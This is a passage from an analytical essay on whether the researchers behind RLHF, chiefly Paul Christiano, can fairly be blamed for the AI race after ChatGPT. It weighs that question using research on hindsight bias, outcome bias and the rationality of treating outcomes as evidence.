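Other parts of the defence rest on later evidence. Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little to revenue was about January 2023. His belief that training on examples worked nearly as well drew on comparisons between OpenAI models that did not exist when he left the company at the start of 2021. The estimate in the footnote of what his work did was made years later. This evidence concerns how much harm the research did, not how much he had reason to expect. He also wrote down his reasons for the decision after critics had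 begun to blame him, and people defending an old decision can misremember the reasoning behind it as easily as its critics can. His first post on the subject dates from 2015, which makes his account more credible.

Habryka attributes to Christiano the argument that if RLHF were commercially valuable, others would already be working on it. This argument deserves more attention than it got, because it was a prediction. If Habryka remembers it correctly, it helps Christiano in one respect, since the opportunity can't have been obvious if companies with a great deal to gain had missed it. But Christiano had little basis for relying on those companies' judgment. He was working on RLHF because he thought most of the field was wrong to dismiss it as impractical, and people who believe something won't work have no reason to find out whether it would sell.

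He concedes more about decisions other than his choice to do the research. In his exchange with Habryka he said it was reasonable to think that launching ChatGPT was "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He also said that the better argument for harm lay in the training of language models. Both remarks separate inventing a technique from deciding to build and release a product with it. The separation is only partial in his case, because he says in his footnote that he was involved in early language model training as well as RLHF.

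### Whether the developers have changed their minds

By October 2023 Christiano granted much of the critics' case about alignment research in general. He told Patel that some alignment makes AI much more usable and so contributes to its other harms, such as letting rulers who now need the cooperation of many people rely on obedient machines instead. If alignment were bad enough, he said, people would not build AI systems. But he thought leaving AI poorly aligned would sacrifice more than most other ways of keeping a margin of safety, and that it would be much better to do without the computing power or the powerful AI. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, though he wasn't sure, because it had also led governments to start preparing.

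He still thought alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He described RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration", something that people should have been doing and probably would have done. He contrasted it with his current theoretical research, which was unusual enough that it might never happen without him.

Patel was unsure how to weigh the two effects if slowing AI is good because it leaves more time for alignment research, but that research also speeds AI up. Christiano replied that giving up alignment research to gain time could be worthwhile only if something other than alignment research was making the world safer in the meantime, such as new policies or better preparation for authoritarian misuse. He thought much more of this was happening in 2023 than two years earlier.

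His defence is therefore stronger for research done in 2018 than for similar research today. The footnote makes the same point about ChatGPT. If the public noticed AI a week early, and everything after that also happened a week earlier, the world lost a week of the quiet period beforehand, when few people were doing much to reduce the risk.

Irving has sounded less comfortable. *What just happened?* quotes his explanation of why he joined the British government's AI Security Institute. Technical safety work in AI companies, he writes, both improves safety and speeds up progress, and he had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risk. He still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He gives this as a reason for leaving, but doesn't say the earlier work was a mistake.

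Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective, though he finds it defensive, and says that almost none of the field's other most influential people have written one. Ngo's evidence about Leike and Amodei mostly concerns what they have done since. Leike has argued for years that AI systems should take over alignment research, and Ngo expects that he played a significant part in Anthropic's recent push for this. Ngo also complains that Anthropic's public discussions of its strategy leave out how Amodei's early racing at OpenAI helped create the problem the company now says it is solving. Neither point establishes what the two men think of their earlier decisions, because someone could regret helping to start a race and still think it best to stay near the front once it is under way.

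## The view that knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

Christiano's critics and defenders are arguing about work that he and his colleagues did between 2017 and 2020, and both sides know that ChatGPT came later. Psychologists have measured two ways that knowing an outcome changes people's judgments, hindsight bias and outcome bias. If both effects carry over to AI research, the people behind RLHF will look more careless than they were.

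### A war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reported the founding experiments. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that few of them would have known about. It described a campaign that the British in India began in 1814 to stop raids by the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave, and the mountains suited their tactics. The older British commanders had learned to fight on plains. British troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

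One group of students read this and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which told them that a particular outcome had happened. Fischhoff asked these groups, too, how probable each outcome was in the light of the passage. He ran one version in English with 20 students in each group, and their average answers were:

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome |
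|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but being told a false ending also raised people's estimates of how likely it was. Only one of the four outcomes could happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the four groups' estimates for the endings they were told add up to 171%.

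Fischhoff got similar results with three other stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about patients in psychotherapy. Across six versions of the experiment he reported 24 outcomes to different groups, and all 24 seemed more probable to the people who thought they had happened. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. He called this "creeping determinism". The name slightly overstates what most of the students did, since only about 2% of those who heard an outcome called it certain.

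He also expressed the effect in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds of a British victory rose from about 0.51 to 1.34, a factor of 2.6. Across the 24 outcomes, the odds about doubled on average. Doubling the odds turns a 10% chance into 18% and a 50% chance into 67%. The factor tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and the largest was 3.5.

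The students' beliefs about the ending also changed which facts they thought important. In a Hebrew version, they rated each statement in the passage for relevance to the outcome on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats scored 4.28 among students who heard no ending, 5.78 among those who thought the British had won, and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. Perhaps students who thought the British had won saw the officers' late caution as the turning point, while those who thought the British had lost saw it as a minor detail. Knowing an ending also led students to rely more on general knowledge from outside the passage.

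Fischhoff accepted that some of this might be learning. Someone who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four very similar wars, and then hears that they won a fifth, has good reason to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances above 50%. The philosopher Brian Hedden has since argued that such shifts can be rational. But Fischhoff thought people imposed much of the apparent wisdom on the evidence, and he ran further experiments to test whether people knew they were doing this.

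### Trying to ignore the ending

He gave 80 other students the stories with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who hadn't been told the endings. This gap was not significantly smaller than the 10.8-point gap in the first experiment. For one ending to a story about a woman in therapy, the average estimate was 52.8% among students told that ending and 34.4% among those who weren't told any.

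The war story gave much weaker results this time. The probability given to a British victory barely rose, from 29.4% to 29.8%, and the probabilities for two of the other three outcomes fell. Fischhoff could find no explanation except chance. Across all the stories, the probability rose for 13 of the 16 reported outcomes.

A third experiment comes closer to what a critic of RLHF has to do. Fischhoff asked 94 students, only some of whom knew an ending, to guess how likely other students who didn't know it had rated each outcome. Students who knew an ending guessed, on average, 8.7 percentage points higher for it than students who didn't. For the British victory, those who knew of it guessed 39.4%, and those who didn't guessed 26.4%. The guesses about other people were close to what students had said about themselves, so the students seem to have imagined other people's ignorance by imagining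 their own. A critic in 2026 who tries to see the world as Christiano saw it in 2017 may do the same, and credit him with a view of the future that the critic acquired in 2023.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before US President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events that they had called very unlikely went on to occur, but almost none of the events that they remembered calling very unlikely did, so they had largely forgotten being surprised.

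This matters for the dispute between Habryka and Christiano over what people said about RLHF before ChatGPT. Both could be honest, and one or both could still be wrong. Habryka sensibly warned that he might be misremembering.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Other psychologists have had mixed results replicating Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome. The research network FORRT's atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*.

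Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.60 times the typical spread of individual answers. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who don't know it.

Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12, which would put the average person who knew the outcome above only about 55% of those who didn't. Their reported interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centered on that figure and excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with finding no significant difference. The interval may contain a misprint.

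The third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed. Pinto looked at whether symptoms of depression were connected with the bias, as Seda and colleagues did, and the atlas quotes Pinto's main result in almost the same words that Seda and colleagues use for theirs. The two reports may therefore describe the same project. If so, there has been one success and one failure, and the size of the effect in this experiment is still uncertain.

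The evidence for the bias is more favorable in research closer to this subject. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific results. In it, people who learn how an experiment came out tend to think the result more likely to recur than people who consider it beforehand. The replication found an effect of d = 0.40 among 608 people, and FORRT's page on the 1977 experiment, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists the replication as successful.

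Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in many laboratory and real-world settings. The bias matters in clinical diagnosis, legal decisions, safety engineering and the evaluation of patents. Patents are probably the nearest parallel to RLHF. A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person before anyone made it, and an invention that has worked for years can easily look like one that anybody would have tried. Judging Christiano's claim that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF involves almost the same question.

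Fischhoff also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. This is discouraging for a field whose members have long known about it. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* describes the Gurkha experiment. Its readers may be better than most people at noticing the bias in an opponent's argument, but there is little reason to think they are free of it.

### Memory, inevitability and foresight

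Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias, which build on one another: distorted memory, a feeling of inevitability and an inflated sense of foresight. To study memory, psychologists compare a person's prediction with what that person later recalls predicting. For inevitability, they ask how far people agree that no other outcome was possible in the circumstances. For foresight, they ask people how easy the outcome was to predict, for example whether a stock's performance was easy to predict when they bought it. Nestler and colleagues found in 2010 that the three forms can vary separately, although Roese and Vohs describe the evidence for this as sparse.

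The levels also seem to have somewhat different causes. Errors of memory come largely from how people store new facts. A new fact strengthens the existing knowledge that agrees with it and leaves the rest unchanged. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, that group misremembered earlier details in ways that fit the ending.

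Recent work suggests that such errors can be a side effect of useful learning. Kreis and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, followed up a 2023 study in which Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur asked people to estimate the populations of countries. People's memories of their estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned only the populations of other countries, and their estimates for new countries also improved. Something similar could easily have happened to people who follow AI. Since 2022 they have watched many AI products attract money and users, and they now have a better sense of what sells. They may remember having had more of that sense in 2019 than they did, even if they have learned nothing new about RLHF itself.

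The feeling of inevitability depends more on explanation. Once people have a clear story about why something happened, they find it harder to imagine a different outcome, and Roese and Vohs report that better stories produce more hindsight bias. Surprising events can also produce more of it, but only if people can explain the surprise. ChatGPT's popularity surprised many people in the field, and RLHF was a neat explanation because it was the most visible difference between the chatbot and the raw language models that had attracted much less attention.

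Emotions matter as well. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) describe a proposal that people cope with disappointment by changing their views of how inevitable or foreseeable an event was. Someone who worked on RLHF and regrets the race might find it easier to live with if they believe it was inevitable. This is a reason to be cautious about the defence that others would have built the same thing. But it isn't evidence that the defence is wrong, and some outcomes do have several sufficient causes.

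Perceived foreseeability is more flattering to critics. Roese and Vohs link it to self-esteem, the wish to see the world as orderly, and how easily an explanation comes to mind. Fischhoff remarked earlier that people enjoy believing they would have known all along what they could only have known afterwards. Habryka may be an exception, because he says he was pointing out the commercial importance of RLHF before ChatGPT's launch. If so, hindsight cannot have given him the idea, but it could have made him more confident in it.

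### Good decisions with bad results

In experiments for *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the exact probabilities to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias.

In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. If the extra five years apply to patients who survive, the operation offers a 92% chance of 15 more years, or 13.8 years on average, compared with 10 painful years without it. That is a good reason to operate, though a patient who badly wanted to avoid an early death might reasonably refuse.

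Twenty undergraduates rated this decision and others from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failure higher 9% of the time, and the two equally 46% of the time.

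Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Yet the seven had rated successes higher, even the four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

The students may have thought the physician in the medical cases knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated the decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that choice 15.1 if they heard that he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if they heard that he would have won.

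Baron and Hershey could tell people what the roulette wheel would have done, but nobody knows what would have happened if Christiano had refused to work on RLHF, so each side has to imagine it. A critic who imagines several quiet years in which to do alignment research is likely to judge refusal more favorably than someone who imagines another laboratory launching the same chatbot a month later. Both may think they are judging only the decision.

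*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each person saw only one outcome, so they couldn't match their answer to an earlier one, and everyone had to show that they understood the 8% risk. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large difference (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77.

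Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count. Those 44 also showed the bias (d = 0.64), although the group is small for estimating an effect. Nearly everyone else was acting consistently with their own standards when they considered the result, so telling them that they were biased might not persuade them unless they also came to believe that the result had no bearing on whether the physician had chosen well.

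Even after hearing that the decision had failed, people on average rated it as correct. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without hearing a result, so their experiment can't show whether failure made people too harsh or success made them too generous. Both probably happened to some extent. Judgments of RLHF have the same problem. The researchers may look worse than they should because a race followed, but if little had followed, a careless decision might have escaped notice.

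Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had suffered injuries. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases.

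These reviewers were judging members of their own profession, as Ngo and Habryka are. But their task was less tightly controlled than the bypass case, because a written summary leaves things out. A permanent injury might be weak evidence that the anaesthetist made a mistake the summary didn't mention, so a small shift in the ratings could be reasonable. A shift of about 30 points between otherwise identical cases is harder to justify this way.

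Baron and Hershey acknowledge that an outcome can be fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. In their experiments, they removed this possibility by giving people all the relevant information. Outsiders judging RLHF do not know everything that OpenAI's researchers expected or discussed in private, so a critic who treats the race as some evidence about those expectations is not necessarily making the mistake that Baron and Hershey measured. The outcome can add less evidence if the researchers wrote down more at the time.

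### Histories written afterwards

Most people with an opinion about RLHF's role in the race were not at OpenAI or DeepMind, and rely on accounts that others wrote later. These accounts can also contain hindsight bias. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) investigated why the bias appears in written work, using one field study and three experiments in the context of Wikipedia. Articles with hindsight bias can increase their readers' bias, so a reader may come to feel that an event was predictable without having made any prediction.

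This can happen even when a writer states nothing false. Causes that fit the known outcome are easier to find than causes that pointed elsewhere, and, according to the dissertation *I knew it all along*, people also give them more weight. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". A history of how safety researchers helped to build chatbots will naturally follow the people whose projects became chatbots. Ngo's history does this, and Mallaby's image of a "starting gun" similarly assumes that a race was waiting to begin.

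Ngo does include some of the views that did not prevail, such as DeepMind's preference for agents in simulated worlds and Hassabis's doubts about RLHF. A reader who keeps these facts in mind will find the race less predictable than one who remembers only the progression from GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

Review by other people may also reduce hindsight bias. In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) found less of it in Wikipedia articles, which many editors can revise, than in individual people. Ngo's posts fall somewhere between a Wikipedia article and one person's memoir. He wrote them alone, but commenters corrected him in public, and he withdrew his claim about the scaling laws paper as a result.

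### How much this could change a judgment of RLHF

Suppose a critic now believes that in 2019 there was a 60% chance that work on RLHF would contribute to a race. If knowing the outcome doubled the odds, which is roughly Fischhoff's average effect, the critic would have said about 43% without that knowledge. If it multiplied them by 3.5, the largest increase in the first experiment, the critic would have said 30%. Either figure is still a serious risk, and the critic could reasonably say that the researchers should have considered it.

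Correcting for hindsight bias matters more when the decision was close. If someone thinks the benefits of RLHF justified a 40% chance of contributing to a race but not a 60% chance, an ordinary amount of hindsight bias would be enough to reverse their verdict. Christiano's defenders would need to show that the case was close in this way, because the existence of a bias does not establish how large it is in a particular critic.

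The experiments may also be a poor guide to the size of the bias here. The students spent less than half an hour on stories about strangers. People in AI safety have lived with the race for four years, many of them know the people involved, and some have changed jobs or lost friends over it, which could make the bias larger. But some critics have spent years thinking about how safety research might speed up AI, and their opinions may depend less on the outcome than a student's opinion of the Gurkhas did. None of these experiments involved judging AI research, and it is not among the fields listed in Fischhoff's 2025 review.

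The relevance ratings suggest a mistake that is easier to check. Somebody who cites the 2022 InstructGPT results to show that researchers should have foreseen the commercial value of RLHF in 2017 is using evidence that did not exist until five years later. The evidence from 2019 was mixed, since RLHF changed a model's style easily but did poorly at summarising. Knowing what came later makes the success with style look like the important result.

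Outcome bias affects a different part of the argument. Christiano's reasons for starting with a simple method would have been the same if the public had ignored ChatGPT. A critic who would have accepted those reasons in that case but rejects them now needs to point to something the researchers knew or should have known, because otherwise the critic is faulting their judgment for bad luck.

Courts and the public can make the same mistake about scientists. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter after they failed to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues discuss the case in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016), and think the court probably credited the group with more knowledge than they could have had. An appeals court acquitted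 the scientists in 2014. But prosecutors had also argued that the group carelessly reassured the public, which could be a fair complaint even if nobody can predict earthquakes. The equivalent complaint about RLHF would be that researchers were careless about a risk they could not measure, and pointing to hindsight bias would not answer it.

### The outcome is still open

Fischhoff's students read about a war that was over. The race that followed ChatGPT is also a known event, so people can overestimate how predictable it was. But both sides care more about a later outcome, whether people will keep control of AI. Critics object to the race chiefly because they fear that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Christiano defends his work chiefly because he thinks alignment research makes an AI takeover less likely. As of late 2026, nobody knows whether a takeover will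 happen, or whether RLHF will have helped prevent it.

People who judge the research now therefore have to combine a known event with a forecast. The false endings in Fischhoff's experiments suggest that the forecast might distort their judgment too. Students who wrongly believed that the Gurkhas had won found a Gurkha victory more probable, so the effect came from their belief about the ending, whether or not it was true. Similarly, someone who is already certain that AI will end in disaster might look back at 2017 and see signs of the disaster. This is an extrapolation, since the students thought they were reading about the past, and a confident prediction may not affect people the same way.

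Outcome bias could later push the verdict in either direction. If AI development went well and methods descended from RLHF turned out to have kept powerful systems under control, many people would probably praise Christiano's decision as far-sighted and regard the race as an acceptable consequence. After a catastrophe, the same decision would look much worse than it does today. Some of that change would be justified, because the outcome will be evidence about how much good or harm the research did. But people would learn very little from it about the choice Christiano faced in 2017, unless it also revealed something he knew at the time.

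## The view that outcomes are evidence of what was foreseeable

People who know that an event happened rate it as more predictable than people who don't. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Brian Hedden (2019) argues that this difference is often perfectly rational. If so, a critic who decided after ChatGPT's launch that the commercial value of RLHF had been fairly predictable may have learned from the outcome how predictable it was.

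Hedden accepts that good evidence can mislead, and that an event happening does not change how strongly the earlier evidence supported it. But people looking back are often unsure how strong that support was, and Hedden thinks the outcome can help them estimate it.

### What an outcome can reveal

Hedden imagines a judge looking back at a person, A, who did not know whether some hypothesis H was true. ES(H) is the degree to which A's evidence supported H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the judge's own probability. One way to define hindsight bias sets a threshold, t, for strong support:

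P( ES(H) > t | H ) > P( ES(H) > t )

The vertical bar means "given". In words, the judge is more confident that A's evidence strongly supported H after learning that H is true. The other definition uses the judge's expected figure, which is the average of every degree of support n that the judge thinks possible, weighted by its probability:

Σ n × P( ES(H) = n | H ) > Σ n × P( ES(H) = n )

In this case, learning that H is true raises the judge's average estimate of the support for H. Hedden gives two independent reasons to think that a reasonable judge will often satisfy both inequalities.

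One reason an outcome can be evidence of what was foreseeable is that the person judging rarely has all the evidence that the person being judged had. In one experiment, jurors read expert testimony about a railway track and judged how likely a derailment had been. A long-time railway employee would have noticed many things that no briefing could convey. If evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment makes it more likely that the employee's observations pointed to one. Similarly, outsiders can read what OpenAI published about RLHF in 2020, but they don't know everything its researchers noticed while using the models. ChatGPT's success makes it somewhat more likely that the researchers had seen signs of that success.

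Hedden's other reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what evidence supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the calculation. One way gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives a 0.1% chance. She thinks each is equally likely to be right, so she gives a particular exposed person a 50% chance of getting the cancer. If she then learns that he got it, she should be 99.9% confident in the higher figure. She has the same data as before, but a much better idea of what they support.

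The published results on RLHF were also hard to interpret. In 2020, careful readers could have disagreed about whether a model that summarised Reddit posts well suggested that RLHF would lead to a popular product. ChatGPT's later success is some evidence for the more optimistic interpretation.

Nobody assessing RLHF is a perfect reasoner, and Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner could always do without this kind of help, though she might be expected to know already what her evidence supported. Suppose she proves a theorem correctly and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make logical errors without noticing. She should become less sure of the theorem, even though her proof is sound.

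Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* reaches the same conclusion by treating a claim about what it was rational to expect as a hypothesis that can be tested against what happens. If it was rational to expect an event, the event will probably happen, so if it doesn't, that is evidence against the claim. The evidence need not be decisive. Someone who is 99.99% sure that a coin is fair, and thinks the only other possibility is that it has two heads, should still be about 91% sure it is fair after seeing ten heads in a row.

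A reviewer can hold researchers only to what the evidence available in 2020 supported, and use the outcome to help work out what that was. Bronfman considers the complaint that it is unfair to criticise a prediction using facts the predictor could not have known. That would be a good complaint against a reviewer who expected researchers to know the future, but not against one who uses the outcome in this way.

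Bronfman allows an exception that may matter more here. Suppose passengers on a sinking ship must each decide whether to board the only life raft, which is slightly less likely to reach shore if it is full. If the evidence favours the raft, more people board it, which makes it less likely to arrive. The raft's safe arrival is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the passengers had good reason to trust it.

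An AI race could be similar. If the evidence in 2017 had clearly pointed to a race, researchers who feared one would have been more likely to hold back, which might have made it less likely. In that case, the fact that a race happened is weaker evidence that they could have foreseen it. The effect is probably the opposite for commercial value, since clear signs of a profitable product would have attracted more companies to build it.

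### How far to move

Suppose a reviewer is unsure whether the evidence available in 2020 supported a 10% or a 50% chance that training on human feedback would make a mass-market product possible. Ignoring the outcome, she finds the two figures equally plausible, so she averages them to 30%.

She then takes into account that a mass product did follow, and assumes for the sake of the example that human feedback unlocked it. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the reading that made this more likely:

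P( 50% reading | product ) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 = 5/6

Her new expected figure is

5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% ≈ 43%

She is therefore right to raise her estimate by about 13 points. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. The same effect would have raised her estimate from 30% to 46%, which is only about three points too high. A correction that removed the whole rise would leave her estimate too low.

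The same reasoning cannot justify a move to 80%, because no weighted average of 10% and 50% can exceed 50%. Even if the reviewer had also considered that the evidence might be much stronger, giving a 5% chance to a reading of 90% and dividing the rest equally between the other two, her figure would have risen only from 33% to about 50%. To reach 80%, she would have needed to give substantial weight from the start to the possibility that success was close to certain on the evidence of 2020.

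If no mass product had followed, the same rule would have lowered her figure to about 24%. Beforehand, she gives success a 30% chance and failure a 70% chance, and the average of 43% and 24%, weighted by those chances, is about 30%, her original estimate. So a critic who would not have lowered their estimate if ChatGPT had failed is not justified in raising it because ChatGPT succeeded.

A reviewer in 2026 has known about ChatGPT for four years, so in practice her starting figure for what the evidence supported in 2020 probably already reflects that outcome. If she starts from 43% for that reason and applies Bayes' rule to the same outcome again, she will count ChatGPT twice and reach about 48%.

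She should also use other things she has learned since. ChatGPT's popularity surprised many people in the field, which is some evidence that the signs had been weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of this much surprise was 90% on the 10% reading and 50% on the 50% reading. The odds in favour of the 50% reading would fall from 5 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and her expected figure would fall from 43% to 39%. Someone who updates on the product's success but ignores the surprise is using only the evidence that favours the critics.

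### Why good records leave less to learn

In examples like this one, a simple formula gives the justified rise:

rise = variance of the possible readings / expected figure before the outcome

The variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their mean. Both readings in the example are 0.2 away from 0.3, so the variance is 0.04 and the rise is 0.04 / 0.3, or about 13 percentage points. If old emails, forecasts or test results narrow the range of plausible readings, the variance falls quickly, and the justified rise falls with it.

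| Readings still open, equally likely | Expected figure before the outcome | Expected figure after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | 30% | 43.3% |
| 20% or 40% | 30% | 33.3% |
| 25% or 35% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 30% only | 30% | 30% |

Records may instead make one reading much more plausible than the other. A reviewer who is 99% sure that the evidence supported only a 10% chance of success should raise her estimate of that chance from 10.4% to 11.9% after learning that the product succeeded. If she knows what the evidence was and exactly what chance it supported, the outcome should not change her estimate.

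### Remembering one's own opinion

Habryka and Christiano disagree partly about what people, including themselves, thought before ChatGPT. Kevin Dorst's *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024) extends Hedden's argument to a person's memory of their own opinions.

Dorst observes that people are often unsure how confident they are. Someone who says that something is 75% likely may actually think it slightly more or less likely. Dorst compares this with guessing someone else's opinion. Suppose you guess that his brother thinks it 60% likely that Dorst likes broccoli. If you learn that Dorst likes it, you should raise your estimate of his brother's confidence, because there was a good chance that his brother knew. Dorst thinks the same applies to your own earlier opinion, if you are unsure what it was and believe that your opinions tended to be right.

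He makes the argument precise with P(e), the probability you originally gave to an event e, and E(P(e)), your best estimate of that probability. T equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Dorst proves that

E( P(e) | e ) > E( P(e) ) if and only if Cov[ P(e), T ] > 0

The covariance, Cov, is positive when P(e) tends to be higher if the event happens. So anyone who is unsure what their earlier opinion was, and trusts it in this sense, should remember the event as having seemed more likely once they know it happened.

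Knowing the outcome may justify only a small change in an estimate of what was foreseeable. Suppose a researcher can't tell whether in 2020 she gave RLHF a 20% or a 40% chance of leading to a mass-market product, and believes either forecast would have been well calibrated. Learning that the product succeeded should move her best estimate of the probability she gave from 30% to 33%.

Readers of the post objected that this confuses remembering with forecasting. If someone wrote down a probability in 2022 for the next presidential election and is later asked what it was, the correct answer is the number they wrote. An answer shifted towards the result is wrong and makes the forecaster look better than they were. Dorst replied that the shift leads to an overestimate only if the original number accurately reported what the person thought. One reader saw no reason to believe in a hidden real opinion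 behind an honest answer, and compared Dorst's reply to a student's claim, after seeing the answers to an exam, to have known them all along.

The objection seems right whenever a person stated a number, because what they said is on record even if what they felt was vague. The people who misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips were therefore wrong. Dorst concedes that the shift is irrational when a person is certain what their earlier judgment was, and that real shifts may be too large.

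His argument is more convincing for opinions that nobody wrote down, which probably include most of what people in AI safety thought about RLHF before 2022. Habryka could reasonably conclude from ChatGPT's success that he had been a little more worried about the commercial effects than he would otherwise have guessed, but not that a passing worry had been a confident prediction.

### Outcomes as evidence in court

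Courts often have to judge a decision after it has gone badly. Maggie Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) defines hindsight evidence as information about an outcome, introduced to prove how likely that outcome was beforehand or how well someone made a decision that relied on estimating that likelihood. She thinks American courts should consider such evidence more often than they do.

In one of her cases, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenters thought this fact could help the jury decide what movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's account of it.

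Wittlin illustrates the reasoning with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Good decisions lead to bad outcomes 25% of the time, and bad decisions do so 75% of the time, so 75 of the 100 bad outcomes come from bad decisions. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a decision was bad should raise that to 75% after learning that its outcome was bad.

That increase depends on the gap between 25% and 75%. If bad outcomes followed 90% of good decisions and 95% of bad ones, the suspicion would rise only from 50% to about 51%. So if an AI race was nearly certain whatever safety researchers did, its arrival is almost no evidence of whether they chose well. A critic who treats the race as strong evidence of carelessness has to believe that careful researchers would have made it much less likely.

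Individual outcomes are often weak evidence even without this problem. Krueger (2020), in *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, considers an experiment where half the participants receive a treatment that raises the average score by 0.4 standard deviations, which he calls a realistic effect. Someone who scores above average has a 58% chance of having received the treatment, compared with 50% for someone chosen at random.

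Wittlin builds on Chris Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003), which sets two conditions for using an outcome to judge what someone else knew. The person must have been in a position to know about the risk, and must now be unable or unwilling to tell everything they knew. OpenAI's researchers may well meet both conditions, since they worked with unpublished models and have had years to forget details. But Sanchirico also treats the outcome as a substitute for missing information, which becomes useless if a reviewer has another way to find out what the researchers knew.

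Sanchirico's thought experiment shows that the inference can be modest even when both conditions hold. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 75 red balls and 25 black, the other with 25 red and 75 black. A group of insiders privately sees one ball drawn from the chosen urn. The experimenter puts it back, then draws a red ball in front of everybody.

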